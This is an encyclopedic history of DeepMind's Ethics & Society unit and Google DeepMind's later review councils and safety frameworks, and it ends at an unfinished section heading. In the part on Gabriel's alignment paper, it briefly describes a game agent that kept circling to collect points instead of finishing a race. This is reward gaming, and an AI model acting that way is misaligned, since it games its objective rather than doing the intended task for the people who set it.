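# From DeepMind Ethics & Society to Google's AI responsibility teams

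## The 2017 unit, Mustafa Suleyman's departure and the end of the name

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit that the London artificial intelligence company DeepMind, owned by Google since 2014, launched on 3 October 2017 to study how AI affects people and institutions. The unit's name dropped out of use around 2019 or 2020, but DeepMind staff continued the work in an ethics research team, a responsible development team and an internal review council that the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, later co-chaired. In April 2023 DeepMind merged with Google's Brain research team to form Google DeepMind. In September 2026 Google moved the laboratory's responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, its public policy and lobbying division.

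The same practical questions apply at each stage of this history: who did the work, whom they reported to, what they could decide, and what they had promised to publish. In 2017 DeepMind was specific about staff and publishing, but much less specific about authority.

### The purchase and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. The company became known for programs that learned to play games, especially AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. Google bought it for £400 million in 2014, according to Shead's *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (2019). Hassabis was chief executive throughout the events of this section. He stepped aside in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

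Google agreed to establish an ethics committee as part of its purchase of DeepMind, sources told The Information, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit*. Very little about this board became public. The Guardian reported that DeepMind had "consistently refused to say who is on the board" or what its members discussed, and would not confirm that they had even met. Three and a half years after the purchase, a Gizmodo writer who looked into the board could not tell what it had done.

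Suleyman gave a partial explanation in an October 2017 interview with Wired UK. He said the board dealt with ethical questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described AGI as an unsolved problem with a horizon of 10 to 30 years. The new unit instead covered the effects of AI already in use or close to it.

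### What the unit was for

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit. Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was the UK's deputy prime minister and had then worked as a policy manager at DeepMind, where Legassick had been a policy adviser, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) described the unit's "dual aim" of helping technologists put ethics into practice and helping society foresee the effects of AI and steer them "for the benefit of all". Their premise was that all AI applications should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes, and they argued that finding out what this means in practice takes research.

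International Business Times listed the unit's research themes as privacy, the economic effects of automation, morality and values in AI, the management of AI risks, and governance and accountability. Quartz, drawing on Wired UK, added algorithmic bias (automated decisions that systematically disadvantage some groups) and autonomous weapons. Legassick and Harding cited Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's work on the consequences of AI for social systems as examples of work they admired. These are critical studies by outsiders, so a company unit that took them as its model was setting itself a fairly demanding standard.

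At the launch the unit had eight full-time staff, and DeepMind planned to bring the number to about 25 within a year. It also had nine partnerships with other research institutions and six outside fellows, whom Futurism's *A World Leader in AI Just Established an Ethics Committee* described as unpaid. The fellows were:

- Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk and superintelligence
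- Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Manchester
- Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University
- Christiana Figueres, a climate campaigner who convened the group Mission 2020
- James Manyika, chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm
- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist and former adviser to the United Nations

Legassick and Harding called the fellows independent and expected "advice and guidance" from them. The fellows also helped write the unit's five principles. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* summarised them: research should bring social benefit, rest on rigorous evidence, be transparent and open, draw on diverse disciplines, and be collaborative and inclusive. Manyika, one of the six fellows, was no longer an outsider by the time of the 2023 merger, when Hassabis named him among the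 colleagues who had coordinated the work across Google.

DeepMind also promised to publish all of the unit's research openly, with the first work to appear in 2018, Quartz reported. This was a real change of practice for a company that would not name the members of its ethics board, though the promise covered only the unit's own work. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch responded to the launch by calling on DeepMind to name the board's members.

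### What it could decide

In the launch post, Legassick and Harding wrote that the unit would conduct and fund interdisciplinary research. They did not give it the right to inspect a DeepMind project, delay a product or turn down a customer. The post did not support Gizmodo's description of a group that would "oversee the responsible development" of AI. Quartz immediately noted that there was "no indication" the group would look into DeepMind's own work. The founders did hope to "challenge assumptions—including our own", but this did not commit anyone in the company to act.

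The unit therefore differed from the ethics board in almost every respect that outsiders could check. The unit had named leaders, published aims and a stated plan to publish, and it worked on the present effects of AI. The board's membership was secret, and by Suleyman's account it worked on a distant technology. The board was more likely to have had authority over the company, since Google had agreed to it as a term of the purchase, but there is no public evidence that it used any.

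DeepMind had already drawn criticism for its handling of health data. According to Digital Health's *DeepMind founder leaves to take up separate AI role with Google* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator found in July 2017 that a trial of Streams, DeepMind's app for detecting kidney injury, had broken the law because the Royal Free hospital trust had not told 1.6 million patients about the use of their data. The article also reports that Suleyman apologised. The ruling came three months before the unit's launch but cannot have prompted its creation, because DeepMind had by then been preparing it for more than a year.

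Quartz noted in a correction to its article that DeepMind had also set up an independent panel of nine experts in February 2016 to examine its work with the National Health Service. So in late 2017 the company had one group reviewing its health work, another said to be considering general AI, and a third doing research on society. None had a published remit to review all of DeepMind's projects.

### An example of the work

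One of the better documented projects is a partnership with the RSA, a London charity that promotes public debate and social reform. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Balaram, Greenham and Leonard thanked "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme" for its support, and particularly Brittany Smith of DeepMind. They studied automated decision systems, which are computer systems that make or inform decisions about people or businesses. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 2,074 British adults in April 2018. Only 32 per cent knew that organisations used AI to make decisions at all. Just 14 per cent knew it was used this way in the workplace and 9 per cent in criminal justice, and 60 per cent opposed the use of such systems in those two settings.

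DeepMind also helped to pay for a citizens' jury, in which between 25 and 29 members of the public met over four days, heard from experts and debated when automated decisions are acceptable. The results appeared in the RSA's October 2019 report, *Democratising decisions about technology*. The jurors were more open to the technology in the health service than in policing, apparently because they trusted the health service more. They wanted unbiased training data, human oversight of significant decisions, and a way to hold a system's operators to account, such as a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. They also thought audits had to be independent and external to be credible.

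This was the kind of open research that Legassick and Harding had promised, though it concerned other organisations' systems. The jurors' conclusions were not especially flattering to technology companies. By their test, a company's internal ethics unit would not be a credible auditor of that company, and DeepMind had never claimed that its unit was one.

Whether the unit grew to 25 people is unclear. The launch figures are the only headcounts that DeepMind gave to the press.

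### To whom the unit reported

DeepMind does not seem to have published whom the unit reported to, but several clues suggest it was Suleyman. Shead wrote that Suleyman, besides running the applied division, "also led the company's ethics work". Suleyman also spoke to Wired about the unit when it opened. A smaller clue is the address of the unit's page on DeepMind's website, which places the unit under "applied", the name of Suleyman's division. *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of public-interest technology, links to an archived copy of the page.

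Taken together, the clues make it probable that Harding and Legassick answered to Suleyman, directly or through someone else in the applied division. But a web address is weak evidence about management, and leading "the company's ethics work" could mean anything from daily supervision to acting as its public face. If they did answer to him, the people studying AI's social effects shared a boss with the people looking for practical uses of it. That could have brought them close to real projects, but it also meant that the executive above them had products to deliver.

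### Suleyman leaves

The applied division, which looked for uses of DeepMind's research in health, energy and other fields, had been weakening before Suleyman left. In November 2018 Google moved the division's health team and its Streams app into Google Health. Shead described this as taking the project out of Suleyman's control. The "earn-out" from the 2014 purchase, the period in which Google still owed the founders payments that depended on DeepMind's performance, ended in March 2019. After that, a founder could leave without giving up those payments.

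On 21 August 2019, Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that Suleyman was on leave after controversy over some of the projects he had led. DeepMind disputed the implication in "placed" that someone else had made the decision, and called it mutual. "Mustafa's taking some time out right now after ten hectic years," the company told reporters, and said it expected him back by the end of the year, according to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019). Suleyman wrote on Twitter the next day that he was taking personal time for "a break to recharge", Business Insider reported.

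Suleyman did not return to his old job, and on 5 December 2019 he announced that he would join Google in January to work with Kent Walker, then its chief legal officer, and Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, on the "opportunities & impacts of applied AI technologies". His title was undecided or at least unannounced. SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019) described the job as helping to shape Google's AI policy. Suleyman left Google in 2022, co-founded the start-up Inflection AI, and has led Microsoft's AI division since 2024.

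Hassabis confirmed the departure the same day in a long post about the company's tenth year, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019). He thanked Suleyman for helping to get DeepMind started and for projects that saved energy in data centres, improved phone batteries and helped patients and clinicians. He did not mention ethics in the tribute or name DeepMind Ethics & Society anywhere in the post, although he listed "ethics and safety research" among the backgrounds from which the company recruited. He also wrote that DeepMind had spent the past year formalising a new leadership team, and he highlighted Ibrahim and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the vice-president of research, among its members.

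### When the name lapsed

No announcement of the unit's closure has surfaced. The evidence that it ended comes from credits, acknowledgements, job titles and old web pages, some of them undated.

An archived copy shows that the unit's page was still on DeepMind's website on 1 August 2019. DeepMind also used the name after Suleyman's leave began. The credits of *AI for everyone*, an episode of the company's podcast, list Harding as "Co-Lead of DeepMind Ethics and Society", and the reading list includes the unit itself. DeepMind (2019) released the episode on 3 September, thirteen days after the news of the leave. The interview may well be older, but someone at the company still thought the title was correct when the episode came out. In these sources, this is the last firmly dated instance of DeepMind using the name.

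The name rarely appears after that. In the acknowledgements of its October 2019 toolkit, the RSA thanked "project partners DeepMind", whereas Balaram and colleagues had thanked the Ethics & Society programme a year earlier. This may just be shorthand. Iason Gabriel also gave his affiliation simply as DeepMind in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper on which values AI systems should follow, but a researcher at any company might do the same. He submitted the paper in February 2020. In the acknowledgements, he listed Legassick among the people "within DeepMind" who had helped, which suggests that Legassick was still there at some point during the writing, possibly as late as the paper's acceptance in August 2020. Gabriel also thanked four of the unit's six fellows (Bostrom, Coyle, Felten and Manyika) as people outside the company, without mentioning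 a fellowship.

The most telling evidence of what became of the unit is an undated profile, Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. It describes Harding as on secondment from DeepMind, where she had set up a team called Policy and Partnerships and led it worldwide. The team combined research with outside engagement, and its aims were to study the "real-world impacts" of AI and to make the technology work "for the benefit of all". Both phrases also appear in the 2017 launch post. Either Policy and Partnerships was DeepMind Ethics & Society under a new name, or it had absorbed enough of the unit for Harding to treat the two as one. The profile also lists a research affiliation at Cambridge's Bennett Institute that Harding took up in 2022, so the new name was in use by about then. Harding's post later passed to someone else, at least temporarily, since an undated OECD profile, *Jennifer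 Bernal*, lists Bernal as the team's acting head.

Harding left between 2022 and early 2024, well after the unit's name had faded from use. She was still formally a DeepMind employee during the secondment, and the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, written shortly before her book came out in March 2024, describes her decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the past tense. It is unclear when Legassick left.

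Two later sources add little evidence about the date. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, has a biography titled *William Isaac* that still places him on DeepMind's "Ethics and Society Team" and mentions a board term ending in 2023. Such biographies often go years without a full revision, and an editor may have added the line about the board to an old text. The Civic Tech Field Guide marks the unit as "put to rest", but its editors gave no date or reason for the closure. They created the entry in February 2022, last changed it in July 2026, and got the founding year wrong by one.

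DeepMind probably stopped using the name between September 2019 and about 2022. The first year of that period is the most likely, because neither Hassabis's post nor Gabriel's paper mentions the name, but these omissions cannot prove it.

### Whether Suleyman's exit ended the unit

A connection between Suleyman's departure and the end of the name is plausible, because the last dated use of the name and the announcement of his move are three months apart. If the unit reported to Suleyman, it lost its senior sponsor just as Hassabis was putting new leadership in place. New executives who inherit a small team often rename it or fold it into a larger one.

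Even so, no public source states that the exit caused the change, and some evidence fits the idea poorly. DeepMind was still crediting Harding as co-lead of the unit after the leave began. Both leaders appear to have stayed when Suleyman left, and there is no sign that the unit's staff followed him to Google, even though his new job there, on the "impacts" of AI, overlapped with their subject. The reorganisation of DeepMind's leadership had also been under way for about a year by December 2019, and could have led to a new name even if Suleyman had stayed.

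Harding's later biographies suggest that the work was divided up. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding* describes her as a co-founder of DeepMind's "policy, ethics and socio-technical teams", whereas in 2017 there was a single unit. Harding kept the policy and partnership work under its new title. The researchers, including Gabriel and Isaac, kept publishing on ethics as DeepMind employees.

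## The ethics research that continued

William Isaac is the best documented link between the Ethics and Society team and the research that followed it. His biography still names the team, and in 2020 he was at DeepMind, writing about bias and power. Iason Gabriel's link to the team is less certain. According to Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), a newsletter interview, he taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked at the United Nations before joining the company. He submitted his paper on alignment a few months after the last firmly dated use of the team's name, but long philosophical articles take time to write, so he may well have started it while the name was still in use.

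The team's name after 2019 is also unclear. The researchers' 2020 papers give only the company's name, and Harding's later biography does not date the separate ethics team it mentions. In March 2025 Google Workspace introduced Gabriel as a staff research scientist in "DeepMind's ethics team". That phrase may be an editor's description rather than an official name, but it suggests DeepMind still had a distinct ethics group more than seven years after the unit's launch.

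### Whose values

Gabriel's 2020 paper is about value alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. He divided it into a technical part (how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode). Some people accept what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like afterwards, which would mean that the philosophical work could wait.

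Gabriel doubted that training methods are neutral between values, since the choice of method may narrow the choice of values before anyone has discussed them. His main example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Its structure is much the same as that of act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Other moral theories fit it less easily. A right, for example, limits what anyone may do to a person however much good would come of it, and it is difficult to guarantee that a system built to maximise a score will respect such a limit. Kantian and contractualist theories are harder still to fit, because an agent has to understand what a reason is before it can apply them.

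Part of this argument has dated, because current language models fluently discuss reasons, which Gabriel thought were well beyond what most AI systems of the time could handle. His point about rights has held up better, since a system can describe a right accurately and still violate it when doing so earns more reward.

Gabriel also did not think engineers could avoid the normative question by having a system infer values from human behaviour, because someone would still have to decide whose behaviour counts and whether to leave out people who behave badly. He compared several possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. Following instructions literally is hazardous. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Since people disagree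 deeply about morality, Gabriel concluded that the main task is to find fair principles they could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the one true moral theory.

His comparison of targets dealt mostly with one person and one agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) considered what happens when an assistant serves one person among many. The researchers observed that developers rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. But people click on things that do them no good. Their preferences can be vague, misinformed or harmful, and people in poor circumstances may come to want only what they can get. An assistant that served its user perfectly could also harm others, so the researchers argued for limits on what users can get a system to do to other people.

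In the interview, Gabriel said the paper took almost two years and began with the question of what would come after language models. He, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling asked economists, sociologists, computer scientists and others to apply their expertise to a world in which "a million or a billion agents" act for people. He was wary of leaving such a world to the market, where each customer would buy the assistant that gave them an edge. He suggested that a coordinated system "could work much better". The 2020 question of fair principles had become a fairly practical one about how assistants should treat each other's users.

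### Bias and power

The unit's interest in algorithmic bias continued in a more radical form in *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), which used theories about the legacy of colonialism to anticipate the harms of new technology. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png was at Oxford. Their central concept is coloniality, the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that persist after colonial rule has ended. The paper uses "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms extend these patterns, for instance in how societies allocate resources.

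One example from Mohamed and colleagues is an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care. It used past health spending as a guide to medical need, and as a result rejected African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients. Mohamed and colleagues attributed the fault partly to large health systems, which had put lower costs ahead of fairness when they bought such tools. Other researchers had already found the bias without drawing on colonial history. The decolonial approach adds the question of who chose the measure and whose interests it served.

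"Decolonial AI" proposed three remedies: a technical practice that examines its own assumptions; "reverse tutelage", in which those at the centre learn from those at the margins; and a renewal of political and emotional ties between communities. These are rather general, and an engineer would struggle to turn them into a pass-or-fail test for a product. The paper also describes a weakness in decolonial theory, whose careless use reduces people's lives to crude pairs such as "the West and the rest".

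The paper is some evidence of the researchers' independence. They wrote that technology corporations could be described as "metropoles of technological power", with citizens and consumers at the periphery. DeepMind belonged to one of those corporations, yet it let two of its employees publish the comparison under its name. They also cited Julia Angwin's work on criminal justice algorithms, which Legassick and Harding had praised at the unit's launch. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind were still producing the kind of criticism that the founders had said they admired.

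### A catalogue of harms

By the end of 2021 the team was writing about a specific technology, the large language model, which learns to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
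- harms from false or misleading information
- malicious uses, such as fraud
- harms from the way people interact with a conversational system
- automation, access and environmental harms, including effects on jobs

Gabriel, Isaac and Legassick all co-wrote the catalogue, so one of the unit's two original leaders was still contributing to DeepMind's ethics research four years after the launch. The catalogue was less ambitious as philosophy than the two papers of 2020, but it was probably more useful to people testing models, because it broke a broad worry into separate items they could look for.

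Weidinger and colleagues warned that people may treat a fluent system as if it were human, and then rely on it too much or tell it things they should keep to themselves. In the 2025 interview, Gabriel described the same danger in AI assistants. He expected people to tell an assistant "all sorts of things" they would never have thought to tell a computer, and he wanted safeguards such as a check-in procedure in which the assistant sometimes pushes back. He did not want to discourage companionship with AI altogether, citing evidence that it could improve people's wellbeing. But he thought such relationships should support users' long-term health without undermining their autonomy, and that an AI system should never pretend to be human.

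By August 2026 a team elsewhere in the laboratory was studying these effects directly. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, lists research on how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, among the responsibility team's duties. The concern had moved from a list of risks to design recommendations and then to routine research. The 2021 paper should not be credited with the last step, because by 2026 regulators, journalists and rival companies were also worried about chatbots' effects on users. Gabriel's interview appeared in a newsletter that promotes Google's products, so the company was happy to publicise his advice, but this is not evidence that its product teams followed it.

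### Which themes faded

Most of the themes of 2017 clearly continued in later work. Gabriel's two papers continue the work on morality and values, *Decolonial AI* covers bias, and the 2021 catalogue covers managing risks. Privacy continued as part of larger projects. The catalogue includes it, and Gabriel's group consulted privacy researchers about assistants. Governance and accountability became more of an internal matter, handled through project review.

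These four papers cover the economic effects of automation less than might be expected for a subject that was a theme of its own. The subject came up again on the website of the DeepMind Institute, the company's series of essays about artificial general intelligence, where Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that advanced AI might cause.

Autonomous weapons faded most as a theme, and none of the four papers is about them. Mohamed and colleagues mentioned them mainly to criticise the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines for AI, for concentrating on weapons and general AI without recognising that conflict zones in developing countries are the first to feel such risks. Four papers are a small sample, and others at DeepMind may have worked on the subject. It had nevertheless become one of the most divisive issues among Google's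 staff by 2026. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Google signed a contract with the US Department of War, announced in April 2026, that allows the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including weapons targeting. More than 600 employees signed a petition against the arrangement.

### Agents and machine consciousness

Gabriel's question about a world full of agents became a larger subject at Google in 2026. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested that general AI may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model, and that people will have to learn to govern and live within such a network. James Manyika had been one of the unit's outside fellows in 2017, and by 2026 he was also introducing the DeepMind Institute to readers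 with Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis.

Like the unit, the institute publishes interdisciplinary work openly. But the unit studied the present effects of AI, whereas the institute's essays are largely about general AI, and senior executives wrote some of them. Executives can presumably get people inside the company to listen more easily than junior researchers can, but they are also less likely to publish something that embarrasses the company.

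The appointment of Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher, added AI consciousness, which was not among the themes reported in 2017. *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times profile, reports that Shevlin joined Google DeepMind about three months after an AI agent wrote to him in February 2026. A Stanford student had set the agent, called Aris, to pursue its own research in its spare time. Its message discussed Shevlin's argument that people may never be able to tell whether an AI system has become conscious. As that argument implies, the email is weak evidence about whether Aris has experiences, since a model trained on human writing can produce such sentences either way.

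Faisal calls Shevlin the company's "first in-house philosopher". Shevlin may be the first with that job title, but Gabriel had already been doing philosophy at DeepMind for at least six years. It is unclear whether the two men work in the same team.

### Freedom to publish and to speak

DeepMind promised in 2017 to publish all of the unit's research openly. The four papers are free to read, and at least one is critical of large technology companies, so open publication continued after the unit's name fell out of use. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company published everything. It is also doubtful whether the promise still applied once other teams had taken over the unit's work.

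A dispute also broke out in late 2026 over staff's freedom to criticise Google after leaving. Many DeepMind employees in London had signed a lifetime non-disparagement clause, which forbids negative statements about the company. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which prompted UK colleagues to check their contracts for the clause.

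Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left that month, was one of those who spoke out despite it. She had worked on using AI to save energy in the electricity grid and was not part of the ethics team. She told Breese that a senior manager had refused her request to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting. She also said that when she shared news articles about the contract on internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". She had been prepared to be fired, but said the possibility of Google suing her was "different".

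Other staff spoke anonymously. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, draws on a Washington Post report that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, some of whom compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One argued that the public often learns about the harms of AI only because employees speak up. It was uncertain whether Google could or would enforce the clause in court, but another employee thought this hardly mattered because the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people".

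Google partly gave way. On 5 November, International Business Times UK reported that Google had said it would no longer restrict new employees after they left, but would leave existing contracts unchanged. That same week, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company, according to Breese. The two statements are compatible, but a promise not to enforce a clause is easier to withdraw than a contract amendment, so a cautious employee might want the amendment.

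The staff in these accounts complained about restrictions on their speech, not about blocked papers, and none was identified as an ethics researcher. But the clause could have affected ethics researchers more than most. They could publish a general paper on the dangers of chatbots while employed, but the clause would have prohibited them from saying publicly, after they left, that Google had ignored their advice.

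## The review council under Lila Ibrahim

DeepMind Ethics & Society had no publicly stated authority to review the company's own projects. By 2022, however, ethical review was a regular step in DeepMind's research, and a committee examined projects, papers and collaborations.

Lila Ibrahim is the executive most closely associated with this process. She joined DeepMind in 2018 as its first chief operating officer, after holding the same post at Coursera, an online education company. According to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), she oversees business operations and growth, with a strong focus on building AI responsibly. In May 2023 she signed a public statement warning that AI posed a "risk of extinction". TNW did not list the teams that answered to her, but she co-wrote DeepMind's fullest public account of project review and later co-chaired the council that carried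 out the reviews. Because she was also responsible for the company's growth, she, like Suleyman, had reasons to want projects to go ahead.

### The Institutional Review Committee

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks, according to Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. They looked for ways to spread a project's benefits, suggested which research to change or slow down, and identified projects that needed outside advice. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not name the members or explain how they settled disagreements. The committee also reviewed papers, so it may have reviewed some of the company's ethics research before publication.

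The committee applied a set of Operating Principles, in which DeepMind committed itself to social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, responsible sharing of knowledge, and diversity, equity and inclusion. DeepMind also ruled out pursuing weapons, certain surveillance tools, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. These four exclusions closely matched those in the AI Principles that Google had adopted in 2018, but DeepMind had its own text.

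### The AlphaFold review

DeepMind has described only one review in detail, that of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment could take months or years. While preparing for the 2020 round of CASP, a biennial test in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have only just discovered, DeepMind's staff realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem of predicting them. They asked how it could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. Many of these questions lay outside their expertise, so they consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

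The main worry was that someone might use the predictions to cause harm. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported that the specialists thought AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers would remain, though future advances would need their own evaluation. Many argued strongly for free and widespread access. They also urged DeepMind to give extra help to underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases, so that the system did not widen existing gaps between scientists.

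The outside experts' advice on uncertainty led to the clearest change. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to keep them and to show how reliable each part of a prediction was, so that biologists would know when to use another method. Keeping them also had a scientific benefit because, according to TNW, low confidence is a good indication that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape.

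The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and put its predictions in a free database run with EMBL-EBI, a public bioinformatics institute. The database first covered every protein in the human body and later more than 200 million proteins. It had prominent labels for areas of high and low confidence. DeepMind also partnered with groups working on neglected diseases and on enzymes that break down plastic.

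The consultation was substantial and changed what DeepMind released. It was also a fairly easy case for an ethics committee, because the experts wanted DeepMind to publish more, and publishing more brought the company scientific prestige. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who included Ibrahim, were describing their own success. A profitable product that reviewers wanted to delay would be a harder test, and DeepMind has not published such an example.

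### From committee to council

In October 2023, Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written at the request of the British government, described a Responsibility and Safety Council that helps to uphold Google's AI Principles. This is probably the Institutional Review Committee under a new name, though no source states this. Google DeepMind wrote that the council had been holding regular review meetings "for more than five years", so they began in 2018 or earlier. Yet in 2022 the company had described only the committee, and it would be odd to leave out a second body doing the same job.

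The date of the change is uncertain. TNW still referred to an "internal review committee" in June 2023, two months after the merger with Google Brain, though it may have taken the phrase from the 2022 post. If the two bodies are the same, DeepMind was already reviewing projects while Ethics & Society existed.

On paper, the 2022 committee drew on experts from many disciplines, whereas the 2023 council consisted of "a rotating set of Google DeepMind senior leaders" chosen to represent different teams and functions. Senior leaders can more easily get their recommendations carried out, but some of them presumably also run the projects under review. By March 2026 Ibrahim co-chaired the council with Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The company called the council "longstanding" and did not mention an earlier name.

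Shane Legg led a second body, the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks from powerful future systems and worked closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. This split resembles the one in 2017 between the ethics board and the Ethics & Society unit, but this time the company named the person in charge of the long-term risks.

A separate group, the Responsible Development and Innovation team, prepared much of the council's evidence. Its staff worked with developers to check whether a proposed model or model update might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, they carried out a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment together, covering the model's risks, benefits and planned safeguards, and revised it during development. The council used this assessment and test results to recommend whether a model should go ahead and on what conditions. Its reviews sometimes led to new safeguards.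 Google DeepMind gave the example of SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated material.

### Where the council enters a release decision

Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the order in which an image generator was tested and reviewed. During development, staff tested it for violent, hateful and sexual content and found that it performed as well as its predecessor or better. Specialists independent of the developers then tested content safety, including child safety, and how the model represented people. Other staff and recruited participants tried to elicit bad behaviour from it. Before launch, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results "to make release decisions". This phrase suggests more power than the recommendations of 2023, although a model card is a short technical summary and may not have been worded to define the council's authority.

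Google's Frontier Safety Framework is a separate set of rules for the most severe dangers. It defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required a response plan whenever tests suggested that a model was getting close to one of these levels. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan, and the document gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. A plan could pause deployment or further development. This is the firmest published statement of the Responsibility and Safety Council's authority, but because the three councils were only examples, Google could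 satisfy the rule without consulting it.

Google's current rules still require approval but no longer name the council as the body that gives it, which makes it harder to find out who does. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that has reached a critical level can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can be exempted from the usual testing if the same function agrees. Google may also consider whether a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that its own release would then add little danger. The section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but no council. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,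 welcomed other parts of the update but called this section "thin" and noted the "limited external accountability".

In its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The same passage describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on long-term questions, but it doesn't mention the Responsibility and Safety Council. That council still existed a month later, when Google DeepMind's website described it as "advising and partnering with research and product teams". The forum may be a meeting of the Responsibility and Safety Council under another name, or a separate group that takes its advice. Read literally, the two descriptions mean that by early 2026 the forum approved models and the council advised.

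### Whether the council can refuse

None of these documents gives the council an explicit veto over projects. Its members' seniority probably makes its advice hard to ignore, and a recommendation not to proceed may in practice be enough to stop a model. But no source identifies a project that the council turned down. Companies seldom announce what they have decided not to build, and a good review process would fix many problems before a refusal was needed. Still, without a public refusal, outsiders cannot tell whether the council stops bad projects or always finds a way to approve them.

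Outsiders do not appear to sit on the council. The company described the members in 2023 as its senior leaders and in 2026 called the council an "internal review group". Outside experts take part at an earlier stage. For the Gemini 3 model, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent testing for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These testers can find a danger that Google's staff missed, but nothing published gives them a vote on whether to release the model. By the standard of the RSA's citizens' jury, they would still be more credible auditors than the council.

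### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

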